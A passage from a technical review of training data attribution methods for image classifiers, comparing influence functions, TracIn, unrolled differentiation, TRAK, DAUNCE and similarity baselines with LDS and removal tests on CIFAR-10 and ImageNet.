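Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a long training run, even if the loss is not convex. But the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice, and presents the PBRF as a way to avoid that form's unrealistic assumptions.

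### TracIn

Influence functions use only the end of training. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives credit for what happened along the way. One step of gradient descent on image i, with learning rate η, moves the parameters by −η∇Lᵢ. This lowers the query's loss by about η times the dot product of the two loss gradients. In principle, TracIn adds up these reductions over every step that used image i. In practice, it uses a set of C saved checkpoints, which are copies of the network from different points in training. Schioppa and colleagues give the score as

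TracIn score of i = (1/C) × (sum over checkpoints of ∇L_query · ∇Lᵢ)

A positive score means that training on the image lowered the loss on the query. TracIn needs no Hessian, but it takes one pass over the training set for each checkpoint, so ten checkpoints on ImageNet would require nearly 13 million training gradients. Developers often publish only a model's final checkpoint, and in those cases nobody else can use TracIn on the model.

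Pruthi and colleagues demonstrated TracIn on ImageNet by showing the training images with the highest and lowest scores for selected queries. Like Schioppa and colleagues' pictures, these images allow a check by eye but don't test any counterfactual.

TracIn also doesn't account for how later training alters an early change to the parameters. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and one step nudges the parameters in a direction with a curvature of 1. Each later step undoes 10% of what remains of the nudge, so after 50 steps only 0.5% is left. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, about 95% is left after 50 steps, but TracIn counts both nudges in full.

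### Differentiating through training

Unrolled differentiation accounts for this decay. Let r be the estimated change in the parameters if image i had no weight. For plain gradient descent with batches of B images, Mlodozeniec and colleagues update r at each training step by the rule

r ← (I − ηH)r + (η/B)∇Lᵢ

where the last term appears only when image i is in the batch, and H is the Hessian for that batch. The factor (I − ηH) gradually erases old changes, while each new appearance of the image adds to them.

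This recursion shows where the inverse Hessian comes from. If the curvature h and the image's gradient g stay constant, erasing and adding eventually balance, and r settles at g/(nh), the value the influence function gives. r settles most slowly in flat directions. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.01, it has covered only 63% of the distance to g/(nh) after 1,000 steps. An influence function computed at that point overstates the effect in flat directions, while unrolled differentiation follows the actual training run.

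The forward recursion follows one training image at a time, so covering ImageNet would take 1.28 million runs. The backward version starts from the query gradient at the end of training. At each step, it updates this gradient and compares it with the gradients of the images in that step's batch. One backward pass scores every training image for one query, but it needs the parameters from every step. For ResNet-18 trained for 15 epochs with batches of 1,024 images, that means storing about 19,000 copies of the network, or nearly 900 GB.

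SOURCE, by Bae, Lin and colleagues, avoids storing every training step by dividing the run into a few segments and assuming that the gradients and curvature stay the same on average within each one. This assumption replaces thousands of multiplications with a formula much like the influence function, which EK-FAC makes practical to compute. Their experiments use six checkpoints.

SOURCE can handle unfinished training and training in several stages, such as fine-tuning a classifier on new data. Influence functions can't, because the final parameters may no longer be at a minimum for the data from an earlier stage. Bae, Lin and colleagues report that SOURCE predicted the effect of removing groups of examples better than existing methods, with the clearest advantage in these two situations. Wang and colleagues improved SOURCE in most of their settings by replacing the EK-FAC approximation with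 ASTRA.

MAGIC, by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, differentiates through one fixed training run to estimate the single-model effect described earlier. It does not assume that training has converged or that there is only one minimum. But the derivative gives the effect of slightly reducing an image's weight, and extrapolating linearly to full removal can still be inaccurate. The scores also apply only to that run, so estimating the average over seeds requires repeating the procedure for several seeds.

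### Errors in methods that follow training

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied where methods that follow training step by step lose accuracy. They compared the methods' estimates with the actual effect of leaving an example out of one update and repeating the rest of the run. Their analysis covers methods that use a first-order approximation, but not MAGIC.

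Errors can arise because the formula does not match how the model was trained, or because the linear approximation is inaccurate. Small numerical differences between runs can also cause errors, but these turned out to matter little.

The largest mismatch was in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers train many modern networks with AdamW. AdamW carries gradients over from earlier steps and divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size. Removing an example therefore changes both the gradient and the scale of later updates. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that includes these effects. The table gives Spearman correlations with the actual results for models trained with AdamW.

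| Model and data | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |

The corrected formula is better in every row, but it still predicts almost nothing at the highest learning rate. Larger steps take the parameters further from the point where the straight-line approximation holds, and the errors build up over the rest of the run. For removals near the end of training, the corrected formula ranks the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates.

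Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. On MNIST, the estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the actual size of the error. The image experiments covered only MNIST, but if the result held on ImageNet, the estimates could show which scores to distrust. A full ImageNet run is long and often uses high learning rates, so first-order methods may do poorly on images from early batches. However, each image appears again in every epoch, so an error in estimating the effect of one early update might matter less when later appearances contribute most of the total.

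### What researchers have tested on ImageNet

The table lists the image experiments that bear most closely on ImageNet. It leaves out tests on text.

| Method | Model and data | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function with an iterative solver (Basu and colleagues) | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Retraining without each of 50 images, for two queries |
| Influence function with Arnoldi iteration (Schioppa and colleagues) | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Looking at the top images |
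| Influence function with Arnoldi iteration (Schioppa and colleagues) | ViT-L32, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | Finding mislabeled images |
| TracIn (Pruthi and colleagues) | ImageNet classifier | Looking at the top and bottom images |
| EK-FAC, ASTRA and SOURCE (Wang and colleagues) | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | LDS |
| AdamW formula (Deng and colleagues) | Small convolutional network, MNIST | Repeating a run without one example in one update |

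Only the experiment by Basu and colleagues compares scores for particular ImageNet queries with the results of retraining, and its measurements were too noisy to show much. The stronger results for ASTRA come from much smaller datasets.

Testing ASTRA on ImageNet would need little new retraining if someone had kept the outputs of the 500 models from Park and colleagues' protocol. A backward pass through training takes more compute for each query. At the speed of their small network, training on all of ImageNet takes about 35 minutes on one A100. If a backward pass takes three times as long and each query needs its own, scoring 100 queries would take about a week.

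## TRAK, attribution from projected gradients

TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) has a retraining test on ImageNet, unlike any of the stronger gradient methods in the previous section. Park and colleagues aimed to match the accuracy of datamodels using only a handful of trained models. They simplify a trained network to a logistic regression, apply a formula that statisticians have used for such models since 1981, and average the results over several networks.

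### One logistic regression for 1,000 classes

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no label from a list of numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the log-odds of "yes". Because the log-odds are linear in the weights, a short formula gives a good estimate of how they change when one training example is left out of training.

A network's margin isn't linear in its parameters, so TRAK first replaces it with a straight-line approximation around the trained parameters θ*:

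m(θ) ≈ m(θ*) + ∇m(θ*) · (θ − θ*)

The gradient ∇m now serves as the list of inputs and the parameters serve as the weights, so for ResNet-18 each image becomes a list of 11.7 million inputs. The "after kernel" in TRAK's name is the table of dot products between these gradients at the end of training. Studies of large networks suggest that this linear approximation can be fairly accurate late in training, when the network's learned features barely change. TRAK leaves out the earlier phase, when they change quickly, and Park and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of its remaining error.

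Logistic regression has two outcomes, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes. One known workaround sets up a problem for every pair of classes, which would mean 1,000², or a million, problems. The correct-class margin m avoids this because the training loss equals log(1 + exp(−m)), the logistic loss for predicting whether the model gives an image its own label. The right answer is "yes" for every training image, so there is only one problem to solve.

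Classes still compete, because each gradient depends on the image's label. For example, a query labeled "canoe" might be compared with two similar training photographs of kayaks, one labeled "canoe" and the other "paddle". A parameter change that raises the log-odds of "paddle" on one kayak photograph usually lowers the log-odds of "canoe" on a similar one. The gradient of the "paddle" photograph therefore points roughly away from the query's gradient, and the photograph's score tends to be negative.

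The match with logistic regression is slightly off for the ImageNet models because Park and colleagues trained them with label smoothing of 0.05, which pulls p toward about 0.95 instead of 1. Training on an image with p = 0.97 would lower its margin a little, while TRAK treats it as raising the margin. This probably matters little, since TRAK gives images with such a high p very small scores.

### Projecting the gradients

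A regression with 11.7 million inputs is still too large, so TRAK multiplies every gradient by a matrix P of random numbers, with one row per parameter and k columns, which shortens each gradient to k numbers. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that, with high probability, the projected gradients have nearly the same dot products as the originals, up to a common scale. TRAK needs only the dot products, because the gradients affect how a linearized network's outputs change during training only through them.

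On ImageNet, Park and colleagues used k = 15,000, compared with 20,000 in their main CIFAR-10 experiments. The table compares the storage needed for full and projected gradients, assuming four bytes per number and 11.7 million parameters for their slightly modified ResNet-18.

| What to store | Full gradients | Projected gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One training image | 47 MB | 60 KB |
| Training set, one model | 60 TB | 77 GB |
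| Training set, 100 models | 6,000 TB | 7.7 TB |
| Matrix to invert | 550 TB | 0.9 GB |

The projection shrinks the matrix by a factor of about 600,000 and everything else by a factor of 780. One can also delete each model's gradients after adding its contribution to the scores, so the gradients of all 100 models don't have to be stored at once.

The projection matrix P would have 175 billion entries and take up 700 GB, so the TRAK software never stores it. Instead, it regenerates the random numbers whenever it needs them. Park and colleagues report that this is over 200 times faster than building the matrix block by block.

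Projection adds noise to the similarity between gradients. Two gradients at right angles have a cosine similarity of zero, but after projection to 15,000 dimensions it varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√15,000, or about 0.008. Among 1.28 million unrelated training images, the largest cosine similarity would reach about 0.04 by chance. With a single projection, it is therefore hard to distinguish a training image whose gradient is only weakly aligned with the query's from an unrelated one.

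### The formula and its matrices

Let φᵢ be the projected gradient of training image i, and let φ(z) be that of the query z. Φ is the matrix whose rows are all the φᵢ, so for ImageNet it has 1,281,167 rows and 15,000 columns. Q is a diagonal matrix with the entries 1 − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives image i its own label. One trained model yields the scores

φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q

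For a single training image, this comes to

score of i = φ(z) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

Multiplying by Φᵀ compares the query with every training image. The factor (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ replaces the inverse Hessian and discounts directions that many training gradients share. Q gives more weight to images that the model hasn't fitted confidently. The formula is close to an influence function with the Gauss–Newton matrix. The loss falls at the rate 1 − p as the margin rises, so the loss gradient of image i is −(1 − pᵢ) times its margin gradient. This minus sign cancels the one in the influence function.

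To see what the matrices do, suppose k is 2, the query has φ(z) = (1, 1), and there are three training images.

| Image | φᵢ | pᵢ | Plain dot product | With (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 0.9 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| B | (2, 0) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The plain dot product, which TracIn uses, gives A and B the highest scores. But the network would learn their shared direction from either one, while only C supports the other direction. ΦᵀΦ has 8 and 1 on its diagonal, so multiplying by its inverse shrinks the first direction eightfold and gives C the highest score. Q then lowers A's score relative to B's because the model already fits A well.

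The projection also makes it possible to invert ΦᵀΦ. Without projection, a model with more parameters than training images has some parameter directions with no training gradient, so the matrix has no inverse. With 15,000 dimensions, there are about 85 training images per dimension, and TRAK doesn't need the damping that influence functions do.

The original formula for logistic regression has two further parts, which Park and colleagues drop. One is a weight of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on each training image inside ΦᵀΦ, which reduces the contribution of images that the model fits confidently. The weight is justified in theory, but their ablations gave better results without it.

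The other is a divisor, 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is image i's share of the curvature. In the earlier example of a mean of three numbers, the removed number supplied a third of the curvature, so dividing the predicted change of −1 by 1 − 1/3 gives the true change of −1.5. These shares add up to k. With k = 15,000, they average about 0.012 on ImageNet, so the divisor would change a typical score by only about 1.2%.

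### Averaging over models and removing small scores

Scores from one network depend on its random seed as well as the data. TRAK therefore repeats the calculation for M networks, each with its own random subset of the training set and its own random projection. Training on subsets brings the target closer to subsampled influence, and so to datamodel weights. Park and colleagues add that subsets help with duplicates, since some networks will have trained on only one of the copies.

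They average two parts of the formula separately and then multiply the averages:

[average of φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ] × [average of Q]

Park and colleagues' stated reason is mainly numerical stability, but there may be another benefit. Suppose networks that trained on a rare image give it p = 0.99, and networks that didn't give it p = 0.2. In the networks that trained on it, 1 − p is only 0.01, so its score would be close to zero. If each network trains on a random half of the data, the average of 1 − p across networks is about 0.4, which better reflects how much a network can learn from the image. This might also explain why they got marginally better results when each network contributed to the scores of all training images, even though the theory behind the formula covers only the images that network trained on.

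The last step, soft thresholding, shrinks every score toward zero by a fixed amount λ and sets any score smaller than λ in magnitude to zero. With λ = 0.1, scores of 0.5, 0.05 and −0.3 become 0.4, 0 and −0.2. For each ImageNet query, Park and colleagues choose λ so that 1,000 scores remain, or 0.08% of the training set. For all 50,000 validation images, that leaves 50 million nonzero scores instead of 64 billion. A zero means that a training image's estimated effect was too small to keep, though the image may still have some effect.

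### The ImageNet results

Park and colleagues measured LDS on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 and plotted it against the number of models each method used. The table gives the values they list, with 95% intervals and computing times on one A100 GPU.

| Method | Models | Time | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 100 | 49 hours | 0.188 ± 0.006 |
| Datamodel | 30,000 | 365 days | 0.1445 |
| Influence function, iterative solver | 20 | over 69 days | 0.037 ± 0.006 |
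| TracIn | 1 | 76 minutes | 0.008 ± 0.006 |

The printed interval for the datamodel is ±0.0006, a tenth as wide as the others. This is probably a misprint for ±0.006, because the intervals come from resampling the same 100 subsets. TRAK is clearly ahead with either interval.

TRAK takes about 29 minutes per model, about 17.5 for training and around 12 for computing and projecting the gradients. Someone who already has suitable trained models would save more than half the time.

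The ImageNet value of 0.188 depends on a large ensemble. It was measured with 100 models, the only ensemble size the TRAK paper's table reports for ImageNet. On CIFAR-2, a single model gave 0.096 and five models gave 0.203, so an ImageNet user with one classifier should expect much less than 0.188.

The baselines had some disadvantages in this comparison. On ImageNet, TracIn used one model while TRAK used 100. A larger ensemble alone probably wouldn't close the gap, because on CIFAR-10, where both used 20 models, TRAK reached 0.271 and TracIn 0.056. The influence function used gradients from only the last layer, because the solver diverged or ran out of memory with more layers. It was also so slow that Park and colleagues computed its scores for only 50 to 100 validation images and extrapolated the time. Their result is therefore weak evidence about influence functions that use all layers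 and a better method, such as EK-FAC or ASTRA.

TRAK scores well below its CIFAR-10 results when applied to ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it reached 0.271 with 20 models and, in a separate experiment, 0.413 with 100 models, more than twice its ImageNet score with 100 models. Greater seed noise on ImageNet may account for part of the difference, but the linear approximation may also be worse for a network that has to separate 1,000 classes.

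### Does TRAK match thousands of retrained models?

Park and colleagues say that TRAK is about as accurate as datamodels and uses, on average, over 100 times less computation. Their table supports this for three image datasets and one text dataset.

| Dataset | TRAK: models | TRAK: LDS | Datamodel: models | Datamodel: LDS | Ratio of computing times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5 | 0.203 | 1,000 | 0.162 | 167 |
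| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.271 | 5,000 | 0.199 | 125 |
| QNLI | 10 | 0.416 | 20,000 | 0.344 | 275 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.188 | 30,000 | 0.1445 | 180 |

TRAK beats the ImageNet datamodel, which was fitted to thousands of trained models, but the datamodels in this table are far from their best. The TRAK paper notes that datamodels can outperform TRAK when given more computation. The ImageNet datamodel had one model for every 43 training images, about a quarter of the ratio in the CIFAR-10 row. Its LDS of 0.1445 therefore reflects the difficulty of estimating 1.28 million weights from only 30,000 models, and it can't serve as an upper bound. On CIFAR-10, TRAK can be compared with a well-fitted datamodel because datamodels from 300,000 networks exist, but ImageNet has no well-fitted datamodel.

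Some evidence for TRAK comes from using it in place of datamodels on other tasks. On CIFAR-10, TRAK scores computed from 100 trained models did about as well as datamodels estimated from 50,000 trained models at finding training images whose removal would change a prediction.

A second case uses Living-17, a dataset of 17 broad classes, each made from four ImageNet classes. Earlier researchers had used datamodels to compare networks trained on it with and without data augmentation, and found that augmentation made the networks rely on spider webs to recognize spiders. Park and colleagues found the same pattern using TRAK scores from 100 ResNet-18 models, with about a hundredth of the computation. This is encouraging, but a single pattern shared by many images is easier to detect than the effect of particular training images on one query.

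### Agreement with datamodel weights

Two methods with a similar LDS can still disagree about individual images. Park and colleagues measured agreement on CIFAR-10 as the Spearman correlation between each method's scores and the datamodel weights, averaged over 1,000 queries. TRAK reached 0.26 with 100 models and 0.19 with 20. TracIn scored 0.00, while influence functions and a cosine-based variant of TracIn each scored 0.03. Random scores gave −0.03, so none of these three methods clearly agreed with the datamodels.

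A correlation of 0.26 is low for two methods meant to estimate the same thing, but errors in both sets of scores reduce it. If each set had a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects and their errors were unrelated, the correlation between the two sets would be only 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. TRAK's correlation with the true effects could therefore be considerably higher than 0.26.

The comparison also covers only training images with a nonzero datamodel weight, so it doesn't show whether TRAK gives the other images low scores. TRAK could order the nonzero-weight images moderately well and still rank many of the others above them. The paper reports this comparison only for CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet the datamodel weights from 30,000 models would be too noisy to answer the question.

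### Which approximations cause the errors

These experiments measure TRAK as a whole, while *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes its three core approximations separately: linearization, projection and the one-step formula for leaving out an example. It compares the result with the exact leave-one-out effect in an idealized setting where the training data come from a known kind of model. It considers two extreme cases, a query identical to training example i and a query unrelated to the training set.

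The table shows how the effect and the errors scale, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors. n is the number of training examples, d is the number of parameters, and B is the length of the true parameter vector, which Tong and colleagues expect to be much larger than one.

| Quantity | Query identical to example i | Unrelated query |
|---|---|---|
| True leave-one-out effect | B²/n | B/n |
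| Error from linearization | B²/n | B/n |
| Error from the one-step formula | B²/n^1.5 | B/n^1.5 |
| TRAK score after projection | (B²/n) × (k/d) | (B/n) × √(k/d) |

The error from the one-step formula is smaller than the effect by a factor of √n, so it hardly matters for a large dataset. The error from linearization is as large as the effect. TRAK scores therefore don't reliably measure the size of an effect, and the exact order in which they rank training examples can also be wrong. But a training example's true effect is B times larger on a query identical to it than on an unrelated one, and linearization preserves that gap.

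Projection can close the gap between the scores of strongly related and unrelated examples, because reducing k shrinks the scores of strongly related examples in proportion to k/d but those of unrelated examples only in proportion to √(k/d). To keep the two apart, k has to be much larger than d/B².

Tong and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters. They divided the 5th percentile of scores among the identical cases by the 95th percentile among the unrelated ones. A ratio above one means that the two groups barely overlap. The ratio was 1.66 for the true effects, fell to 1.49 after linearization, and stayed there with the one-step formula. Projection to half the number of parameters reduced it to 1.11, to a quarter 0.89, and to a tenth 0.42. They found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Linearization distorted the amounts but kept much of the ranking,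 while a small k damaged the ranking.

The main theorems don't cover a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, because they require fewer parameters than training examples. If the same scaling held, k/d would be 1/780, and the gap between strongly related and unrelated images would shrink by a factor of √780, or about 28. The gap would remain detectable only if B were well above 28, and nobody knows what B would be for such a network.

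The theorems are less worrying than they sound because they describe scores from one model with one projection, while TRAK draws a new projection for each model. Averaging over 100 models should reduce the projection noise by a factor of about ten. TRAK's LDS on ImageNet is also far above zero with k = 15,000, so the projection can't have erased all the useful information.

A larger k isn't always better in practice. Park and colleagues found on CIFAR-2 that LDS rises with k and then falls. They suggest that a small projection acts as a regularizer, much like damping. Larger ensembles could benefit from a larger k, perhaps because averaging removes the extra noise.

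The analysis supports using TRAK to shortlist training images when investigating why a kayak was labeled "canoe". The top-ranked images probably include some with large effects, but the ranking doesn't establish that the third image matters more than the thirtieth, and a score doesn't measure how much the margin would fall if that image were removed.

### Newer methods on CIFAR-10

TRAK is no longer the most accurate gradient method on small image datasets. Wang and colleagues report an LDS of 0.6 for ASTRA on CIFAR-10, using an ensemble of ResNet-9s. TRAK scored 0.413 in a separate evaluation, also with a ResNet-9 ensemble. The two evaluations used different queries and trained the networks differently, so the difference of 0.19 is only a rough measure of ASTRA's advantage.

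*DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids both the projection and the matrix inverse. It starts from one trained model and makes many slightly different copies of it.

1. For each copy, draw a random subset of the training data and a random number for each example in it.
2. Continue training the copy on an objective that keeps it close to the original model but pushes it randomly toward or away from each example.
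3. Record the loss of every training image and every query in every copy.
4. Score a training image by the covariance between its loss and the query's loss across the copies. In their experiments, dividing by the standard deviations, which gives the correlation, worked better.

If the losses on two images rise and fall together when the parameters are randomly perturbed, both losses depend on the same directions in parameter space. The perturbations are largest in directions where the loss is flat, so the covariance between the two losses has approximately the form of an influence function, including the inverse Hessian. Pan and colleagues report a consistently higher LDS than TRAK on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9, and results comparable to or sometimes better than influence functions with EK-FAC. They attribute TRAK's lower accuracy to the information lost in projection, which agrees with the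 theoretical analysis.

On ImageNet, DAUNCE with 100 model copies would need only about 0.5 GB to store the training losses, against 77 GB for one model's projected gradients. But correlations estimated from 100 copies are noisy. For training images unrelated to the query, they would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the largest among 1.28 million images would exceed 0.4 by chance. CIFAR-10 has fewer training images that could produce such false matches, and each contributes more to a prediction on average. DAUNCE's published advantage over TRAK might therefore shrink on ImageNet unless it used many more copies.

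## Image similarity and the test of removing top-ranked images

LDS tests random changes to the training set, but someone who wants a classifier to stop labeling a kayak "canoe" wants to remove specific images. The removal test covers this case by removing the training images with the highest scores for the query, retraining, and checking whether the prediction changes. Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, consider this test a better guide than LDS to whether a method is useful for debugging. They also found that ranking images by similarity, which uses nothing from the classifier, can do as well on the test as methods that need thousands of trained models.

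### Running the test

For one query and one attribution method, the test has four steps.

1. Rank the training images by score and remove the top k.
2. Train several models with different seeds on the remaining images.
3. Average their margins on the query, or count how many of them still predict its label.
4. Compare the result with models trained on the full dataset and with models trained after removing k random images.

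This section uses Ilyas and colleagues' definition of the margin, under which a prediction is correct when the margin is positive. Whether a prediction flips depends on both the starting margin and the size of the fall. For example, a fall of 1 flips the prediction for a query with a margin of 0.5 but not for one with a margin of 6. The average fall in the margin is therefore worth reporting alongside the share of flipped predictions.

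### Data support and how to search for it

Researchers often measure how many training images they have to remove before the prediction flips. Ilyas and colleagues define a query's data support as the smallest set of training images whose removal makes the average margin across models negative. This average can be negative even when most models are right. For example, if five models have margins of 1, 1, 1, 1 and −6, the average is −0.4, but four of them are right. Singla and colleagues instead count correct predictions and treat the query as flipped when at most half of the models get it right.

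Finding the true data support would require testing every possible set of training images. ImageNet has about 3 × 10⁵⁴ sets of just ten, so researchers use an attribution method to choose which sets to test. Ilyas and colleagues removed the images with the highest datamodel weights, in sets of 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280, and trained 20 models for each set size. They then interpolated to estimate how many images must be removed for the average margin to reach zero. For example, if the average margin is 0.8 after removing 80 images and −0.4 after removing 160, the estimate is about 133 images.

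The crossing point is noisy. When they removed that many images and retrained, only 67% of the queries flipped. Removing 20% more images raised the share to 92%, so they report the larger image count, which would be 160 in the example.

If removing the 160 top-ranked images flips a prediction, the data support is at most 160, but removing a smaller set might also flip it. Suppose a prediction depends on two interchangeable photographs. Removing either one alone has little effect, so a method could rank 100 other images above them, and the search would then give an estimate above 100 when the true answer is two. For the same reason, a search that finds no such set doesn't show that the prediction is robust. Of two rankings for the same query, the one that leads to the smaller set is better for estimating data support.

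For about half of 300 random CIFAR-10 test images, Ilyas and colleagues found a set of 250 or fewer training images, at most 0.5% of the dataset, whose removal flipped the classifier's prediction. For 20% of the test images, removing fewer than 40 was enough. The best of the other rankings they tested, which included influence functions, TracIn and distance in a trained classifier's internal representation, needed over 600 to flip the same share. Mislabeling training images had a stronger effect than removing them, and giving about 35 chosen images the label of the strongest competing class was enough to flip half of the test images.

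This search required 160 training runs per query. At the training speed of the small ImageNet network described earlier, those runs would take about four days on one A100.

### Ranking by similarity

A network's last internal layer turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features, and similar images tend to have similar features. Similarity attribution ranks training images by how close their features are to those of the query image. Ilyas and colleagues found this method much weaker than datamodels, but they used features from a ResNet-9 trained on the CIFAR-10 labels.

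Singla and colleagues took the features from a separate network trained with MoCo, a self-supervised method. Without using labels, MoCo trains a network to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same image and different features for different images. Singla and colleagues trained a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and downloaded a single ResNet-50 for ImageNet. At 2,048 features per image, those for the whole ImageNet training set take up about 10 GB.

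The simpler of the two similarity measures is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two images' lists of features. The other, which worked better, is an exemplar support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier trained to separate the query image from all the other images in its class. It then ranks those images by which side of the boundary they are on and how far they are from it. If nearly every canoe photograph shows water, but only the query and a few others show a red hull, the boundary depends mainly on the red hull because water doesn't help to separate the query from its class. The other red canoes therefore rank highest.

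The ranking covers only training images with the query's label. On CIFAR-10, ranking all the training images found fewer flips. This is unsurprising, because a similar image with a different label often supports the competing class, so removing it would help the model classify the query correctly. But the restriction gives the method label information that its features lack, and Singla and colleagues describe it as a choice for their own ranking. If TRAK and datamodels could pick images from other classes, the restriction may explain part of the difference in results.

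### Results on CIFAR-10

For each of 100 test images, Singla and colleagues removed up to 1,280 training images and retrained a ResNet-9. They used bisection to find the smallest number of removals that flipped the prediction. The search starts with the maximum and, if the prediction flips, tries half as many images. It then keeps halving the range that must contain the answer. With seven steps per test image and five models per step, each method took 3,500 training runs. The table gives the share of test images for which each ranking produced a set whose removal flipped the prediction.

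| Ranking | Models behind the scores | Under 500 images removed | Up to 1,280 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo similarity | 1 | 23% | 55% |
| Datamodel | 10,000 | 23% | 31% |
| TRAK | 20 | 16% | 28% |

With 100 queries, the difference between 23% and 16% could be chance, but 55% is clearly above the other two. Nearly all of that lead comes from removing more than 500 images, which is over a tenth of the query's class. A sparse datamodel might also have fewer than 1,280 images with positive weights, which would make the rest of its list arbitrary.

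Similarity matched the estimate from datamodels fitted to 300,000 models for 14 of the 100 queries and was worse for most of the rest. The two methods were nearly equal when Singla and colleagues changed labels instead of removing images. Fewer than 30 wrong labels flipped the predictions for 47% of the queries with similarity, 50% with those datamodels and 20% with TRAK scores from 100 models. An adapted version of the similarity score had an LDS of 0.08, compared with 0.22 for the same TRAK ensemble.

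Several comparisons help to explain what the ranking depends on:

- Features from two other self-supervised methods, SimCLR and BYOL, also beat features from a network trained with labels, but features from a third, DINO, did not.
- Features from vision transformers trained on ImageNet still did well at flipping a CIFAR-10 ResNet-9, although the dataset, architecture and training goal were all different.
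- DreamSim, a measure tuned to match human judgments of similarity, was no better than MoCo.
- A ranking by the cosine similarity between the classifier's own gradients did worse than MoCo overall, but better for queries that flip after fewer than 200 removals.

Singla and colleagues also reused all the rankings to flip the predictions of a different network, MobileNetV2. TRAK and datamodel scores from the ResNet-9 lost much of their accuracy. Similarity now did better than TRAK with 100 models and datamodels with 50,000, but still worse than datamodels with 300,000.

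### Results on ImageNet

The ImageNet test used ResNet-18 networks with 67% accuracy and 30 validation images that a majority of four trained models classified correctly. Singla and colleagues removed up to 1,000 training images per query. Ranking by similarity gave a sufficient set of fewer than 130 images for 16 of the 30 queries, and for four of those queries the set had fewer than 16. The sets from TRAK were much larger.

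This is one of the few retraining tests on ImageNet for particular queries, but it is small. With 30 queries, the share that flips after fewer than 130 removals could be from about 35% to 70%. The TRAK scores came from one or four models and 4,096 projected dimensions, while Park and colleagues used 100 models and 15,000 dimensions. Singla and colleagues stopped at four models because the stored data took up 160 GB. The result therefore shows that similarity beats a very small TRAK ensemble. Singla and colleagues left datamodels out of the comparison because of the computation they need.

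To save computation, they trained only one model at each of the seven steps, or 210 models per method across the 30 queries. Seed noise can therefore send a search in the wrong direction, and no later step corrects it. Suppose that removal had no effect and that 40% of retrained models got a query wrong anyway. The search would report 125 images or fewer only if the models trained without 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 images were all wrong, which has a probability of 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. Chance therefore can't explain 16 such results in 30, but the number of images reported for any single query is unreliable.

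### Two explanations for the success of similarity

Singla and colleagues conclude that visually similar training images have the most impact on a prediction. If that is right, an attribution method doesn't need the classifier it is explaining, because any reasonable network trained on the same images will depend on roughly the same ones for a given prediction. The success with MobileNetV2 and with features from another dataset supports this. But visual similarity can't fully explain an image's impact, since the datamodels with 300,000 models found smaller sets of images whose removal changed the prediction, and their top images looked less uniform.

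Another explanation is that a ranking can pass the test by removing many images similar to the query, even if it doesn't identify which ones matter most. If a classifier decided by a vote among the training images near the query, 200 labeled "canoe" and 100 labeled "paddle", removing any 101 of the canoe images would change the result. A ranking that found the 200 but put them in random order would do as well as a perfect one. Real networks don't classify by voting, but the example shows why a large removal mostly tests whether a method has found the right group.

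In both explanations, the similar images matter as a group, but the explanations differ on whether an image's rank within the group matters. The CIFAR-10 results fit the second explanation better, because ranking by similarity pulled ahead when many images were removed, while ranking by the classifier's gradients did better where removing fewer than 200 was enough. One could test this by removing the 100 nearest images in one run and 100 chosen at random from the nearest 200 in another. If both lower the margin equally, the exact ranking adds nothing.

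A ranking can pass the removal test even when its scores come from an untrained network. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) trained a small network on 500 examples and computed scores with four attribution methods, using both the trained network and its random initial weights. In both cases, removing the top-ranked examples flipped more predictions than removing random ones. Gradients at the initial weights still depend on the pixels and the label, which is probably enough to find similar examples of the same class before the network has learned anything.

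### Contrary evidence from CLIP

The CLIP removal experiment described at the start suggests, however, that thinning out the neighborhood isn't always enough to do well on this test. Removing the 400 nearest neighbors lowered the similarity between picture and caption by only 0.11, while removing TRAK's choices lowered it by 0.36. Removing 400 pairs chosen by TracIn had no significant effect, so using gradients doesn't guarantee success either.

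Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model trained on short texts that state facts. Removing the texts that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy on related questions by 34%, compared with 10% when removing the texts with the most similar wording.

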